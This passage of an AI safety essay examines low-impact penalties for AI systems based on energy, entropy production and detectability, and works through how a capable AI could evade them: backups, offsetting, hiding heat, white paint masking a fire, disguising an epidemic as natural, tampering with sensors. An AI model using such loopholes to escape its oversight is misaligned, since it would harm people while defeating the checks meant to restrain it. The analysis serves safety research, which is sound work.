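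Armstrong and Levinstein's noisy wire provides the second kind of baseline. It works even if the wire almost never fails, because a probability conditional on ¬X doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is. But people who found the AI off would probably try again. If they got it running an hour later, the baseline would also contain a working AI, and the comparison would mostly measure the effect of an hour's delay. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and point to separate methods for making the AI ignore later attempts. They would also hide from the operators whether the AI is running, so that any visible difference comes from its decisions rather than its presence.

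A backup AI causes a similar problem. Suppose two AIs share a task that uses 10 GWh, and each would do all of it if the other failed. Each compares the world with one in which it is off:

10 GWh with both AIs − 10 GWh with only the other = 0

Neither has any effect by this measure, although together they use 10 GWh. Armstrong first noticed the problem. A single AI could also create it by building a backup during one task and then treating its part in the next task as making no difference.

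The opposite can happen when many small effects add up. If a thousand AIs each raise a county's electricity use by 0.1 percent, each one's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation, but together they double it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, though they call this a patch for one issue and don't guarantee that there are no others. It might work for the backup, because each AI would calculate as if the other were absent. It is harder to see how it helps with the thousand AIs, since each one's effect is small even when the others are off.

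The idea can also let AIs do something important. In one example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, and each supplies one coordinate. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. The laser will miss in those worlds, so each AI predicts that its answer will have little effect. Because both are actually on, the laser deflects the asteroid.

*Stasis incentives* are reasons to keep the world from changing. An AI penalized for every departure from its baseline might manipulate its programmers into doing whatever they would have done without it. It might set up a weather-control system so that its later actions can't disturb the weather again. In an extreme case, it might spread across galaxies to keep everything close to its expected state. An energy penalty could create the same incentive on a smaller scale. If the AI's answer leads people to buy heaters,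 the AI can reduce its penalty by stopping them from switching the heaters on.

*Offsetting* means cancelling an effect with a second action. Suppose an AI finds a cure for cancer and is penalized for changing the world's death rate. It could return the rate to its baseline by killing as many people as the cure saves. An energy rule allows something similar. The average person accounts for roughly 21,000 kWh of primary energy a year, so a million survivors would use about 21 TWh. The AI could offset this by shutting down power stations until other people had used 21 TWh less, which would leave total energy use unchanged but those people without electricity. A rule based on entropy has a similar problem.

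Some offsets are desirable, though. Naiff and Goel point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again before leaving. They suggest that some pressure to undo recent effects may be useful, but that undoing old ones is more dangerous because people may have made decisions that rely on them.

### Cut-offs in distance and time

Limiting the count to a certain distance only partly helps. Light travels past the orbit of Jupiter in an hour, so a limit near the Earth excludes several planets and all the stars, but the Earth's atmosphere alone is enough to saturate the charge. A limit of one kilometre would exclude most of the atmosphere, but also a fuel depot two kilometres away.

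A time limit of a few days would stop the count before the weather had diverged very far, but the AI could wait until the limit had passed, as it could with any accounting period. Multiplying the charge by e^(−t/τ) would reduce it gradually and avoid a sudden deadline, but would still reward delay. If τ is one day, a 91 GWh fire that starts after 30 days adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a kilowatt-hour to the count. If τ is one year, delaying the fire for 14 years brings its charge under the 100 kWh budget.

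These delays help the AI only if its objective still counts the result when it arrives. An AI whose task score and penalty both end after an hour gains nothing from a fire next month. It also has no reason to avoid one, because the penalty doesn't count harmful side effects that appear after the hour.

### Which effects should count

Counting only predictable effects excludes the hurricane that nobody could foresee, but it still includes many effects that are unimportant. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone alive would be trivial in comparison. Measuring by energy gives the same ranking, since the Earth's motion around the sun has about 2.7 × 10³³ joules of kinetic energy,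 and changing that by one part in a trillion involves about as much energy as humanity uses in four years. To exclude the orbits, a designer would have to make the value judgement that people care less about them than about human lives.

It is also hard to decide whether the penalty should cover the consequences of the task itself. If an AI paints every car pink, people will notice, and penalizing the AI for that could give it a reason to blind them. Exempting everything that follows from the finished task would remove that incentive, but it would also exempt a paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. People tell the two cases apart by judging which consequences are acceptable.

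Armstrong and Levinstein mention a case in which even a harmless act has large predictable effects, because the news that an AI had done something might influence economic policy and the development of AI. There might then be no value of μ that allows the AI to do anything useful but prevents it from doing something dangerous. They suggest leaving the content of the AI's message out of the penalty, by comparing a world with the AI to a world without it that receives the same message. This penalizes the AI for affecting the world in any other way, but doesn't restrict the message itself.

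These examples show that a measure of impact depends on values, but Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think that defining one is easier than defining values in full. The measure has to be accurate mainly for acts with a small impact, since for other acts it only has to be high enough to deter the AI. It can use stand-ins for things people care about, such as the presence of the moon, whose disappearance would affect many of those things. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can also agree that it is a major event. If they disagree about how major an event is, the measure could use the highest rating anyone gives. But with enough people, somebody will rate almost any act highly, which would bring saturation back.

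If the list contains too many variables, the AI may refuse to do useful work, which people will notice, but if it leaves out something important, the AI may exploit the omission before anyone notices. Armstrong argued that designers can write thousands of physical constraints more easily than they can define "life" or "love", and that he wouldn't know where to start looking for a way round a few million of them. Another participant was unconvinced by a design whose main virtue was having no obvious flaw, and guessed that a clever opponent would have about a 1 percent chance of finding a loophole on each attempt. At one attempt every three days, the chance of finding one within a year would be about 70 percent.

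Even a simple variable, such as the amount of iron in the atmosphere, has to refer to the iron itself. If it refers to a sensor reading, the AI can tamper with the sensor. If it refers to the AI's own estimate, Naiff and Goel warn that the AI has an incentive to change its world model until it believes its impact is low. Some commenters thought that getting an AI to care about the iron itself would already require solving much of the problem of giving it human values. Armstrong replied that doing so requires only definitions of physics and position.

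A less ambitious use of an impact measure avoids some of these judgements. The AI could list the largest predicted effects of a plan and ask its operators which ones they accept. For a cancer cure, they might accept longer lives and emptier hospitals but reject the power cuts. The operators would only have to judge the effects of one plan, but they would still depend on the AI to predict those effects and report them honestly.

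## Entropy production as the measure

Neither a fuel-depot fire nor looking up a fact changes the total energy in an AI's future light cone, so a rule based on that total counts them the same. Measuring entropy avoids this problem because processes create entropy and no later event can destroy it. The fire turns 3.3 × 10¹⁴ joules of chemical energy into heat at about 300 K, which creates about 1.1 × 10¹² joules per kelvin (J/K) of entropy. An AI answer that uses 0.24 Wh creates about 3 J/K.

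Singh and O'Neill (2021), in *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics*, write the second law for a region that exchanges energy with its surroundings as

dS/dt = Ṡₑ + Ṡᵢ

where S is the entropy in the region, Ṡₑ is the net entropy that enters across the boundary each second, and Ṡᵢ is the entropy that irreversible processes produce inside. Ṡₑ can be positive or negative, but Ṡᵢ is never negative.

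An entropy budget has to limit the rate of entropy production, Ṡᵢ, because a system's entropy, S, can stay constant or fall even while the system produces entropy. A 10-kilowatt server at a steady temperature produces 33 J/K of entropy every second, but its own entropy stays constant because the cooling water carries the entropy away. *Physical basis of sustainable development* (2016) compares the sunlight reaching the Earth with the infrared radiation leaving it, and concludes that the Earth's entropy is falling. Singh and O'Neill instead treat the Earth's entropy production as balancing its net export of entropy over a long enough period.

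Counting entropy production also avoids some of the problems with counting energy. Warm water flowing into a server room carries entropy in, but its warmth alone doesn't produce any. Charging a battery counts only to the extent that the charger wastes energy. If the outside temperature is fixed, entropy production equals the exergy destroyed divided by that temperature.

### Two proposals

A LessWrong user called akeshet suggested an entropy penalty in response to a talk by Yudkowsky. In the talk, an AI scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and Yudkowsky goes through the flaws of a penalty based on how far the AI moves the world from some reference state. akeshet asked whether a more physical penalty would be harder to get round, and proposed charging for the additional energy consumed, or the additional entropy created, because of the AI's actions. The intuition was that highly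 destructive acts typically consume a lot of energy. As a formula, the entropy version is

U = u − μ[S(a) − S(∅)]

where S(a) is the entropy produced if the AI follows plan a, and S(∅) is the entropy produced if it does nothing.

Stephen Fowler's proposal limits a rate instead of a total. He offered it for Yudkowsky's *strawberry problem*, which asks how to get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level without doing anything weird or disruptive. The task is modest in its result but very hard to do, so it tests whether people can direct a highly capable AI and get it to stop. Fowler would require the predicted entropy production of the local region to stay close to what it would be if the AI didn't act:

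|σ_R(t; a) − σ_R(t; ∅)| ≤ δ for every t up to H

Here σ_R(t; a) is the predicted entropy production per second in region R at time t under plan a, and H is the time at which the rule stops applying. He thought this would exclude almost all unexpected strategies that involve a high level of optimisation.

To use the rule, a designer would have to choose R, H, δ and the model that makes the predictions. If R is one laboratory, the rule doesn't count a machine in the next building. For the period, the designer needs both an end date and an interval over which to average. A 3-kilowatt kettle produces 10 J/K per second while it is on, but only 0.02 J/K per second averaged over a day in which it runs for three minutes.

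δ would have to be at least 33 J/K per second to allow a 10-kilowatt strawberry laboratory. Setting δ as a percentage of the no-action rate would let the same rule apply in any region, but it fails where that rate is close to zero. In a cold, sealed vault, switching on a torch would exceed any percentage. Arbital's *Low impact* describes Yudkowsky's horror at seeing a proposed impact penalty whose denominator could approach zero. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort further reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

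The strawberries themselves require producing hardly any entropy. Suppose each has 20 million cells and it takes 1,000 bits to describe each cell. Arranging matter to fit the description of one strawberry requires producing at least 2 × 10⁻¹³ J/K elsewhere, while a year's work in the 10-kilowatt laboratory produces about 10⁹ J/K, so nearly all the entropy comes from the method. People who have discussed the task disagree about whether it needs something like nanotechnology or just an enormous amount of ordinary laboratory work. If both would work, an entropy limit favours whichever wastes less energy, which could well be the nanotechnology.

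### Two nanoseconds of sunlight

Turning 100 kWh into heat at 300 K creates

3.6 × 10⁸ J ÷ 300 K = 1.2 × 10⁶ J/K

For comparison, the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts from a sun whose surface is at about 5,800 K, and radiates the same power to space at about 255 K. If we treat this as heat flowing from the hotter temperature to the colder one, it produces

1.2 × 10¹⁷ W × (1/255 K − 1/5,800 K) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J/K per second

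At that rate, the Earth produces as much entropy as the 100 kWh budget in 2.7 nanoseconds. Gibbins and Haigh (2020), in *Entropy production rates of the climate*, also account for the entropy of the radiation itself and for scattered sunlight. They find about 1.3 J/K per second per square metre, or 6.6 × 10¹⁴ J/K per second for the whole planet, which shortens the time to 1.8 nanoseconds.

That rate is for the widest of three boundaries, the *planetary* boundary, which includes all matter and radiation. The *transfer* boundary includes only processes that move heat from one part of the climate to another, including by radiation. The *material* boundary leaves out all radiation and counts only processes such as wind, rain and the mixing of air. All three cover the same physical space, from the ground to the top of the atmosphere.

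Gibbins and Haigh also used a simple climate model to see how each rate changes with the climate. They first strengthened the greenhouse effect enough to warm the surface by 5.5 °C, then made the planet more reflective, which brought the surface back to its original temperature. The last two columns compare each rate with its value in the original climate.

| Boundary | Rate (mW/m²K) | Time to match 100 kWh | Greenhouse warming | Warming cancelled by reflection |
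|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 1,279–1,312 | 1.8 ns | no change | −4% |
| Transfer | 67–76 | 31–35 ns | +18% | +12% |
| Material | 27–48 | 49–87 ns | +29% | +22% |

The choice of boundary changes the rate of entropy production by a factor of at least 27. It also determines whether making a warmed planet more reflective leaves it producing more or less entropy than at the start.

Nobody could detect the effect of 100 kWh on any of these rates. Three models give planetary rates that differ by up to 33 mW/m²K. Over the whole Earth, that difference equals the entropy produced by using up 14 million of the 100 kWh budgets every second. All human energy use accounts for about a hundredth of a percent of the planetary rate.

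Measuring a smaller region is of limited help. One square kilometre of ground and the air above it produce as much entropy in about a second as using the entire 100 kWh budget would. A cloud that raises the area's reflectivity from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the rate by roughly 400,000 J/K per second, as much as a 120-megawatt data centre adds. Ordinary changes in the weather could therefore hide an AI's use of such a data centre. Entropy production is easy to measure in a sealed room, but there the rule is again an energy cap in different units.

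Measuring only what crosses the boundary is also unreliable over short periods. Singh and O'Neill consider it reasonable to ignore changes in the climate's stored entropy when averaging over more than a year, but not at a single moment. Gibbins and Haigh suspect that heat stored in the oceans skewed an earlier study's results, because an imbalance in the entropy crossing the boundary can look like a change in production. An AI could exploit this by storing its waste heat in a buried, well-insulated tank. Entropy production would rise at once, but instruments at the boundary wouldn't detect it until the heat leaked out.

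Fowler's rule partly avoids these problems because it limits predicted changes, so sunlight that is the same in both predictions cancels out. But then the operators depend on the model and have no practical way to check it against the world. Singh and O'Neill report that climate models often treat irreversible processes inconsistently, leave some out, or contain spurious sources of entropy from the numerical method. An AI that searches for plans with low predicted entropy production would tend to find plans for which such errors make the prediction too low.

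A general law for how much entropy a region produces would simplify the model. In the 1970s Garth Paltridge proposed that the climate settles into the state that produces entropy as fast as possible. Singh and O'Neill call this principle controversial and say that theoretical and modelling problems hinder its broad acceptance.

### Putting out the stars

Someone who liked akeshet's idea replied with a humorous objection and another they considered fatal. The humorous one was that a penalty strong enough to stop the AI from doing bad things would also stop it from doing anything except rush to turn off the stars, because stars produce entropy.

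In the formula, S(a) − S(∅) is negative when the AI prevents entropy production, so subtracting it raises the score. The sun produces about 6.6 × 10²² J/K of entropy each second as heat flows from its core to its surface. Putting it out one second earlier would prevent about 5 × 10¹⁶ times the entropy produced by using 100 kWh. If μ is large enough to make the AI careful with 100 kWh, preventing that much entropy adds more to the score than any task whose score can't exceed 1. Arbital mentions another odd case, in which a naive impact measure might be lowest when all the matter in the universe is frozen.

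An AI that can't reach the stars would still have the same incentive on a smaller scale. An average person accounts for about 8 J/K of entropy per second, including the entropy from energy that others use on their behalf. Cutting off the power to a town of 10,000 people could save up to 80,000 J/K every second.

The obvious repair is to stop rewarding reductions, so that the penalty becomes

μ × max(0, S(a) − S(∅))

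Putting out the sun then scores no better than leaving it alone. Fowler's rule goes further by limiting changes in both directions. It forbids extinguishing the sun, which would lower local entropy production by far more than δ. But it also forbids putting out a house fire. A 10-megawatt fire produces about 33,000 J/K per second, a thousand times the laboratory's δ, and the house burns down in the no-action prediction. The designer could allow firefighting by using a one-sided penalty instead, but that penalty would ignore power cuts.

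Both versions need a baseline. The person who raised the star objection doubted that "what would happen if you did nothing" has a purely factual answer, and expected any solution to involve subjective choices that match those of humans. One of Fowler's readers worried more about chaos, and suggested dropping the comparison with inaction and instead learning which parts of the world carry important effects forward. Fowler answered that a reasonably accurate approximation of the no-action case would be enough.

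That answer works fairly well for chaos, as it does with energy, but it doesn't settle what "doing nothing" means. If the AI's server draws 5 kilowatts while idle, the baseline depends on whether inaction means idling or being switched off. These two baselines differ by half the laboratory's δ, and more accurate predictions won't help the designer choose between them.

### Hiding a fire with white paint

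Even a one-sided penalty leaves room for offsetting, because the world constantly produces entropy and the AI can prevent some of it. Results from Gibbins and Haigh suggest this could be easy. Raising the Earth's reflectivity from 0.30 to 0.35 lowered the planetary rate by 51 mW/m²K, since scattered sunlight carries much less entropy than the heat the Earth radiates after absorbing it. If a smaller area responds in proportion, making one square metre reflect half the sunlight it used to absorb, as seen from space, would prevent about 0.5 J/K per second. That would offset the full 100 kWh in 27 days. About seven hectares treated this way would offset the fuel-depot fire within a year. Clouds and haze would hide some of the paint, so the area needed would be larger, but not large enough to be a serious obstacle.

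White paint is harmless, and many people would welcome it, but it would allow the AI to burn the depot and stay within its limit. If the boundary is drawn around the whole planet, the full increase in reflectivity would allow machines to use about 400 times as much power as humanity does today.

To prevent offsetting, the designer could add up only the increases:

R = Σ max(0, S_i(a) − S_i(∅))

where S_i is the predicted entropy produced in one small cell of the region. The depot's cell now counts in full, and the painted field doesn't reduce the total. This is a real improvement, though the AI could still offset one process with another inside the same cell. Smaller cells make that harder, but they also charge the AI for moving a process from one place to another. If a baker uses a different oven because of the AI's advice, the new oven counts as an increase and the old one doesn't cancel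 it.

Another repair tries to separate what the AI is responsible for from what it isn't. The critic who raised the fatal objection considered a first version, in which the AI isn't responsible for anything that would have happened without it. They expected such patches to fail eventually, because the AI would still search for loopholes its designers missed.

### A kettle and a vial

Entropy production failed as a measure because many plans completely rearrange the world but hardly increase entropy. The figures in the table are for the case where all the energy ends up as heat at 300 K. The steel figures are upper limits because finished steel stores some of the energy.

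| Act | Energy | Entropy produced |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a vial that contains a pathogen | 1 J | 0.003 J/K |
| Writing a short AI answer | 860 J | 3 J/K |
| Boiling a litre of water | 340 kJ | 1,100 J/K |
| Overwriting ten terabytes of records | 400 kJ | 1,300 J/K |
| One person living for a day | 8.4 MJ | 28,000 J/K |
| Using the 100 kWh budget | 360 MJ | 1.2 × 10⁶ J/K |
| Running the 10-kilowatt laboratory for a year | 320 GJ | 1.1 × 10⁹ J/K |
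| Making 100 tonnes of steel for a bridge | 2,000 GJ | 6.6 × 10⁹ J/K |
| Burning the fuel depot | 330,000 GJ | 1.1 × 10¹² J/K |

Boiling the kettle produces over 300,000 times as much entropy as opening the vial. Destroying the only copy of a country's land records produces about as much as making tea, and far less if the records are encrypted and the AI only has to delete the key.

Killing someone can lower total entropy production. A living person produces about 0.3 J/K of entropy per second by turning food into heat, which Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* (2024) gives as an everyday example of how entropy grows. Over 40 years this adds up to about 4 × 10⁸ J/K, while the chemical energy in a dead body can produce only a few million J/K as it decays. A one-sided penalty, which counts only increases in entropy, would therefore be very small for the death, and a penalty that also rewarded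 reductions would favour it.

The best defense of Fowler's rule is that it can work even if entropy doesn't measure harm, as long as disasters change entropy production by more than δ in either direction. An epidemic would do that if the model predicted it and it happened within R before H. If δ is 33 J/K per second, the loss of five people and the energy used on their behalf would be enough. But so would five people leaving the region for a holiday, which means the rule would catch the epidemic only by forbidding almost everything that changes where people are.

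Some disasters might not change the planetary rate of entropy production at all. In the greenhouse experiment, 5.5 °C of warming had no effect on it. When Gibbins and Haigh produced the same warming by making the planet less reflective, the rate rose by 4 percent. An AI penalized for planetary entropy production would therefore have a reason to prefer greenhouse warming to warming from lower reflectivity. The model leaves out changes in clouds and compares settled climates instead of following the transition, so the real effect of greenhouse warming would probably not be exactly zero. Warming would change the transfer and material rates, but so would attempts to reverse it.

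There is also a theoretical reason why large rearrangements can produce little entropy. In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C describes how an agent that already has information about a system can order it without producing any entropy. Suppose a row of switches is in a random pattern and the AI's memory holds an exact copy. The AI flips each switch that its copy lists as on, and every switch ends up off. The memory still records the starting pattern, so the process is reversible and needn't produce entropy. In principle, an AI that knows more about its surroundings could change more of them within the same entropy budget. For now this applies to ideal machines, since real ones produce far more entropy than the ordering requires.

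### Burning the wood now or later

akeshet's penalty applies to a total and Fowler's limit to a rate, and the two can disagree about the same act. The laboratory can run within its δ for a year, by which time it has produced as much entropy as 876 of the 100 kWh budgets. A lorry that burns fuel at 200 kilowatts produces 670 J/K per second and breaks the limit as soon as its engine starts, even if it travels only to the end of the street.

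Totals have a further problem when the free energy would have run down anyway. Suppose an AI burns a tonne of dry wood that would otherwise have rotted. Burning it creates about S₀ = 6 × 10⁷ J/K at once. Rotting creates the same amount eventually, because it breaks the wood down into much the same substances. If the wood rots so that a fraction e^(−t/τ) is left after time t, the extra entropy that the AI has caused by time H is

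S₀ × e^(−H/τ)

With τ at 20 years, the AI has caused 95 percent of S₀ if we stop counting after one year and 37 percent if we stop after 20. If we stop after 78 years, the extra amount is below the 100 kWh budget. Whether the fire exceeds the budget, and by how much, therefore depends on H.

*Physical basis of sustainable development* traces the idea of the *heat death of the universe*, a final state with no free energy left, to Kelvin in 1852. Big Think's *If everything eventually dies and decays, is there a way to prolong* considers whether a civilisation could control the galaxy's energy budget to make it last longer. Saving the stars' fuel and using it slowly would produce less entropy per second than leaving the stars alone. Over a long enough period, though, it might produce about the same total, so a penalty on total entropy production would give an AI no reason to care whether the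 fuel had supported anyone.

This convergence isn't exact. Heat released at 3 K creates a hundred times as much entropy as the same heat released at 300 K, so the total also depends on where the energy ends up. Some stores of free energy also don't run down by themselves on any timescale that matters. The hydrogen in the oceans won't fuse unless somebody builds the reactors, so fusing it would change the total for billions of years. The problem mainly concerns wood, food, sunlight and other energy that would become heat anyway, but this includes most of the energy that living things depend on.

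A limit on the rate takes into account when energy is used, which seems closer to what people care about. It catches explosions and fires better than slow changes, because an AI that added just under δ every second would never exceed it.

### One crystal, several entropies

Fowler suggested that the change in entropy production could be measured objectively. Objective measurement is less straightforward for entropy than for energy, because a system's entropy depends on which of its properties one chooses to describe.

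In a 1965 paper, Jaynes argued that asking for a crystal's entropy is meaningless without first choosing a description of the crystal. In his example, experimenters might describe a crystal of Rochelle salt by temperature, pressure and volume in one set of experiments, and by temperature, strain and electric polarization in another. Each description gives a different entropy function for the same crystal.

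Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines two kinds of argon that are identical except that only one dissolves in "whifnium", an element nobody has discovered yet. Chemists today would assign no entropy change to mixing the two. Someone with whifnium could tell them apart, and would assign an increase of

ΔS = nR ln 2

for equal amounts, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. For a tonne of argon this is about 144,000 J/K, or 12 percent of the 100 kWh budget, although every atom moves in the same way in both accounts. Neither chemist has made a mistake. Jaynes contrasts this with energy, which he regards as a property of the atoms themselves.

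His warning about hidden variables matters more for a capable AI than for a chemist. If someone manipulates a property that isn't in our description, we may see entropy fall in violation of the second law as we formulated it. An AI that discovered such a property could obtain work that its designers don't account for, or make its recorded entropy production too low.

Some physicists dispute that entropy depends on the observer. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that outside equilibrium the right counterpart of thermodynamic entropy is Boltzmann's, which is defined for an individual system and doesn't need a probability distribution to represent an observer's beliefs. But calculating it still requires grouping microscopic states that count as the same on a large scale. Daniel C proposes measuring a state by the length of the shortest computer program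 that describes it, which also removes the observer's beliefs but starts with a similar grouping. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010), a blog post about a related approach, argues that entropy is always relative to a prior weighting of the possible states, called a background measure.

For most purposes this barely weakens Fowler's claim. A designer can publish a list of variables, such as temperature, pressure and chemical composition, and everyone who uses that list will get the same answer. When a heater turns electricity into heat, the different descriptions give nearly the same figure for the entropy it creates. The climate boundaries differ by a factor of at least 27, which is a larger source of disagreement than hidden kinds of argon.

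Entropy's dependence on the chosen description is a more serious problem where the AI could do harm while producing little entropy. In terms of temperature, pressure and chemical composition, a vial of a dangerous virus may be almost indistinguishable from a vial of a harmless one, and a disk of land records from a disk of random numbers. The designer could add genetic sequences and the contents of disks to the description, but would need some basis other than total entropy for choosing them.

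### Do disasters need more entropy than useful work?

Fowler conjectured that the entropy production an AI needs for economically useful tasks is well below what it would need to cause an existential disaster. If S_useful is the most entropy that any task on the permitted list requires, and S_disaster is the least that is enough for a disaster, the conjecture is

S_useful ≪ S_disaster

A designer could then set the budget anywhere between the two. Fowler gave no figures for either side.

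The conjecture is convincing for disasters that require a lot of physical work quickly. Covering a continent with machines, or taking the planet apart for raw materials, would produce vastly more entropy than answering a question or making a strawberry. Even a one-megaton nuclear explosion produces about 1.4 × 10¹³ J/K, more than ten million times what the 100 kWh budget allows. People discussing the strawberry problem often have these disasters in mind, which helps explain why an entropy limit appealed to Fowler.

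But S_disaster is a minimum, so a single disaster that produces little entropy is enough to lower it. The laboratory that makes strawberries within its limit could culture a pathogen instead, and a year of its work produces less entropy than making the steel for one bridge. It is uncertain whether a laboratory of that size could cause a disaster on the scale Fowler meant. Causing one through persuasion might produce even less entropy. The two pistol shots in Sarajevo in 1914 released a few hundred joules in total, which corresponds to about 2 J/K of entropy. Historians disagree about how likely a war was without the shots, but they are an example of an event that mattered despite releasing very little energy.

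Counting the consequences as well as the AI's own work would raise both S_disaster and S_useful. A war produces a great deal of entropy even if the message that starts it doesn't, and a cure that keeps a million people alive adds about 8 million J/K per second through the energy used on their behalf. The conjecture must therefore use the same boundary for both, and much of its appeal may come from counting the consequences of the disaster but not those of the useful task.

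One test would be to list useful tasks and possible disasters, estimate the minimum entropy production each requires using the same system boundary, and check whether the two ranges overlap. Based on the table, they probably would if the tasks included construction, but might not if the tasks were limited to short answers and the disasters to physical takeover. A limit for that narrower purpose could still be useful if other measures dealt with pathogens, deleted records and persuasion.

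A second test could use simulated worlds in which agents do useful jobs and can also cause serious damage. Researchers would vary δ and record how many jobs and how much damage remained possible at each value. They would then repeat the test with more capable agents. Better planning and more efficient machines reduce the entropy needed for both the jobs and the damage, so a value of δ that allows the jobs but prevents serious damage with one agent might not do so with a more capable one.

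## Measures based on information instead of heat

An entropy budget barely distinguishes a disk of land records from a disk of random numbers, because it ignores what people can learn from them. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, found a way to put a number on how uncertain someone is. If someone gives each possible answer to a question a probability pᵢ, their uncertainty in bits is

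H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a person is about the answer to a question. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 0.08 bits for a yes-or-no question whose answer is 99 percent certain, and zero once the person knows the answer. Several proposals use it, or quantities derived from it, to measure how an AI changes what people can find out about the world or what the AI can do next.

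### A coin under a cup

Suppose the possible answers are all the microscopic arrangements of a system in equilibrium, with the probabilities that follow from its large-scale description. The thermodynamic entropy is then

S = (k ln 2) × H

One bit therefore corresponds to 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K of entropy. Releasing 100 kWh as heat at room temperature creates entropy equivalent to 1.25 × 10²⁹ bits, which is also the number of bits that 100 kWh can erase at the Landauer limit.

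For most other questions, thermodynamic and Shannon entropy have little to do with each other. A six-gram copper coin at room temperature has a thermodynamic entropy of about 3 J/K, or 3 × 10²³ bits. If the coin is tossed and hidden under a cup, a person's uncertainty about which side is up is 1 bit. Lifting the cup removes that uncertainty without cooling the coin. Shannon entropy depends on the question and what the person already knows, and no equivalent of the second law prevents it from falling when they learn the answer.

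A designer who uses Shannon entropy can pick questions that matter to people, such as who owns a field or which virus a vial contains. The designer also has to specify whose probabilities to use. A penalty on an AI usually uses the AI's own predictions.

### Could anyone tell that the AI was on?

If no record of a nineteenth-century Londoner survives, so that nobody today can tell whether the person existed, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein use this example to suggest that an AI has a low impact if its effects vanish into the noise of the world. Their test works as follows:

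1. Take a slice of the AI's future light cone, for instance everything that exists 50 years after the start signal.
2. Reveal a randomly chosen proportion ρ of the data in the slice to an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.
3. Compare how probable those data are if the AI was on with how probable they are if it was off.
4. Increase ρ until the expected ratio passes 10 to 1 in either direction. R is the smallest ρ at which this happens.

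The AI estimates in advance what the ideal reasoner would conclude; nobody carries out the test. Revealing the whole slice to the reasoner at once wouldn't help, because it might always detect the AI. For example, the sea washes away a footprint, but if the basic laws of physics are reversible, the difference the footprint made survives in the motion of the water molecules.

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the evidence in bits, so the threshold is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Suppose each record in the slice answers a yes-or-no question, and the AI raises the chance of a "yes" from 50 to 60 percent. The average evidence from one record is

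0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) = 0.029 bits

The reasoner needs about 115 independent records to reach 3.3 bits. If the AI raises the chance only to 50.1 percent, an effect a hundred times smaller, each record gives about three millionths of a bit, and the reasoner needs 1.15 million records, ten thousand times as many.

These figures are averages of the bits, whereas the formula averages the ratio. A few samples with high ratios by chance can raise that average, so the formula reaches the threshold with about half as many records.

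### A penalty with the wrong sign

As written, the formula gives the larger R to the AI with the fainter effect. Armstrong and Levinstein correctly describe R as the amount of information needed to detect the AI, but their general formula, U = u − μR, subtracts it, so an AI that maximized U would try to make its presence as obvious as possible. The idea still works if the designer replaces ρ with a quantity that falls as ρ rises, but the choice of quantity matters. The table compares two such quantities for a slice of ten billion records.

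| Measure | Chance raised to 60% | Chance raised to 50.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed | 115 | 1.15 million |
| ρ, as in the formula | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 − ρ | 0.99999999 | 0.9999 |
| log₂(1/ρ) | 26 | 13 |

Using 1 − ρ corrects the sign but gives both AIs almost the same penalty, so it saturates again. The logarithm separates their penalties and is zero if the reasoner needs the entire slice.

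Naiff and Goel restate a simpler version of the test, the expected difference between the two probabilities, but they leave out the absolute value, so increases and decreases could cancel out.

### An epidemic that looks natural

An AI might try to pass this test by making a catastrophe look natural. Suppose an epidemic has a 1 percent chance of happening without the AI, and the AI makes it certain without leaving any trace of its involvement. The epidemic alone favours "on" by 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits, so the AI fails to hide. The disguise works only if the catastrophe had at least a 10 percent chance of happening without the AI.

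However, the AI could make the epidemic more likely without making it certain. If it raises the chance from 1 to 30 percent, the expected ratio is 9.5, just under the threshold of 10. The AI could also prepare a disaster that happens after the date of the slice. Suppose it buries a weapons laboratory that accounts for 100 of the ten billion records, and finding any one of these would make "on" a million times more likely. The expected ratio passes 10 after about a thousand records, because even a tiny chance of such strong evidence raises the average. If the designer averaged bits instead, it would take about 20 million records, and the laboratory would count as a smaller impact than that of the AI that shifts every record by a tenth of a percentage point.

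Averaging ratios therefore seems safer, but it would treat a buried box of receipts bearing the AI's name the same as the laboratory. The test measures how distinctive the AI's traces are, which has no fixed relation to how much harm they do.

Even a harmless success can leave strong evidence that the AI was on. If it finds a cure and doctors use it, that evidence will be in hospital records everywhere. Leaving the content of the AI's message out of the comparison helps, but then nothing restricts the message itself. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest comparing only worlds in which people later announce that the advice was good. In their example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it is off, a random selector recommends one instead. People make the announcement if the chosen stock does better than all the others. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, so the announcement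 alone provides about 10 bits of evidence that the AI was on. Both worlds in the new comparison contain the announcement, so those 10 bits no longer count. The AI still has to keep the rest of the world close to one in which the random selector happened to pick the best stock.

This works for stocks because luck could have produced the same result. It is much less useful for a cure that nobody would find by chance. A random string of 100 letters matches a particular message with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁷⁰. Armstrong and Levinstein consider putting a person or a chatbot in the box as the alternative sender. That would make a coherent message unsurprising, but it wouldn't make a correct description of an unknown cure much more likely.

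### Narrower futures

A powerful AI might also make the predicted future less uncertain. Armstrong and Levinstein expect predictions to spread over many possible outcomes without the AI, but to concentrate on a few if the AI pushes the world hard towards its goal. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes without the AI, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and the AI's plan leaves only four equally likely ones, which is 2 bits. The plan has then reduced the uncertainty by 8 bits.

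Yudkowsky proposed a related measure of optimisation power in 2008. It ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and finds what share of them are at least as good as the one it achieved:

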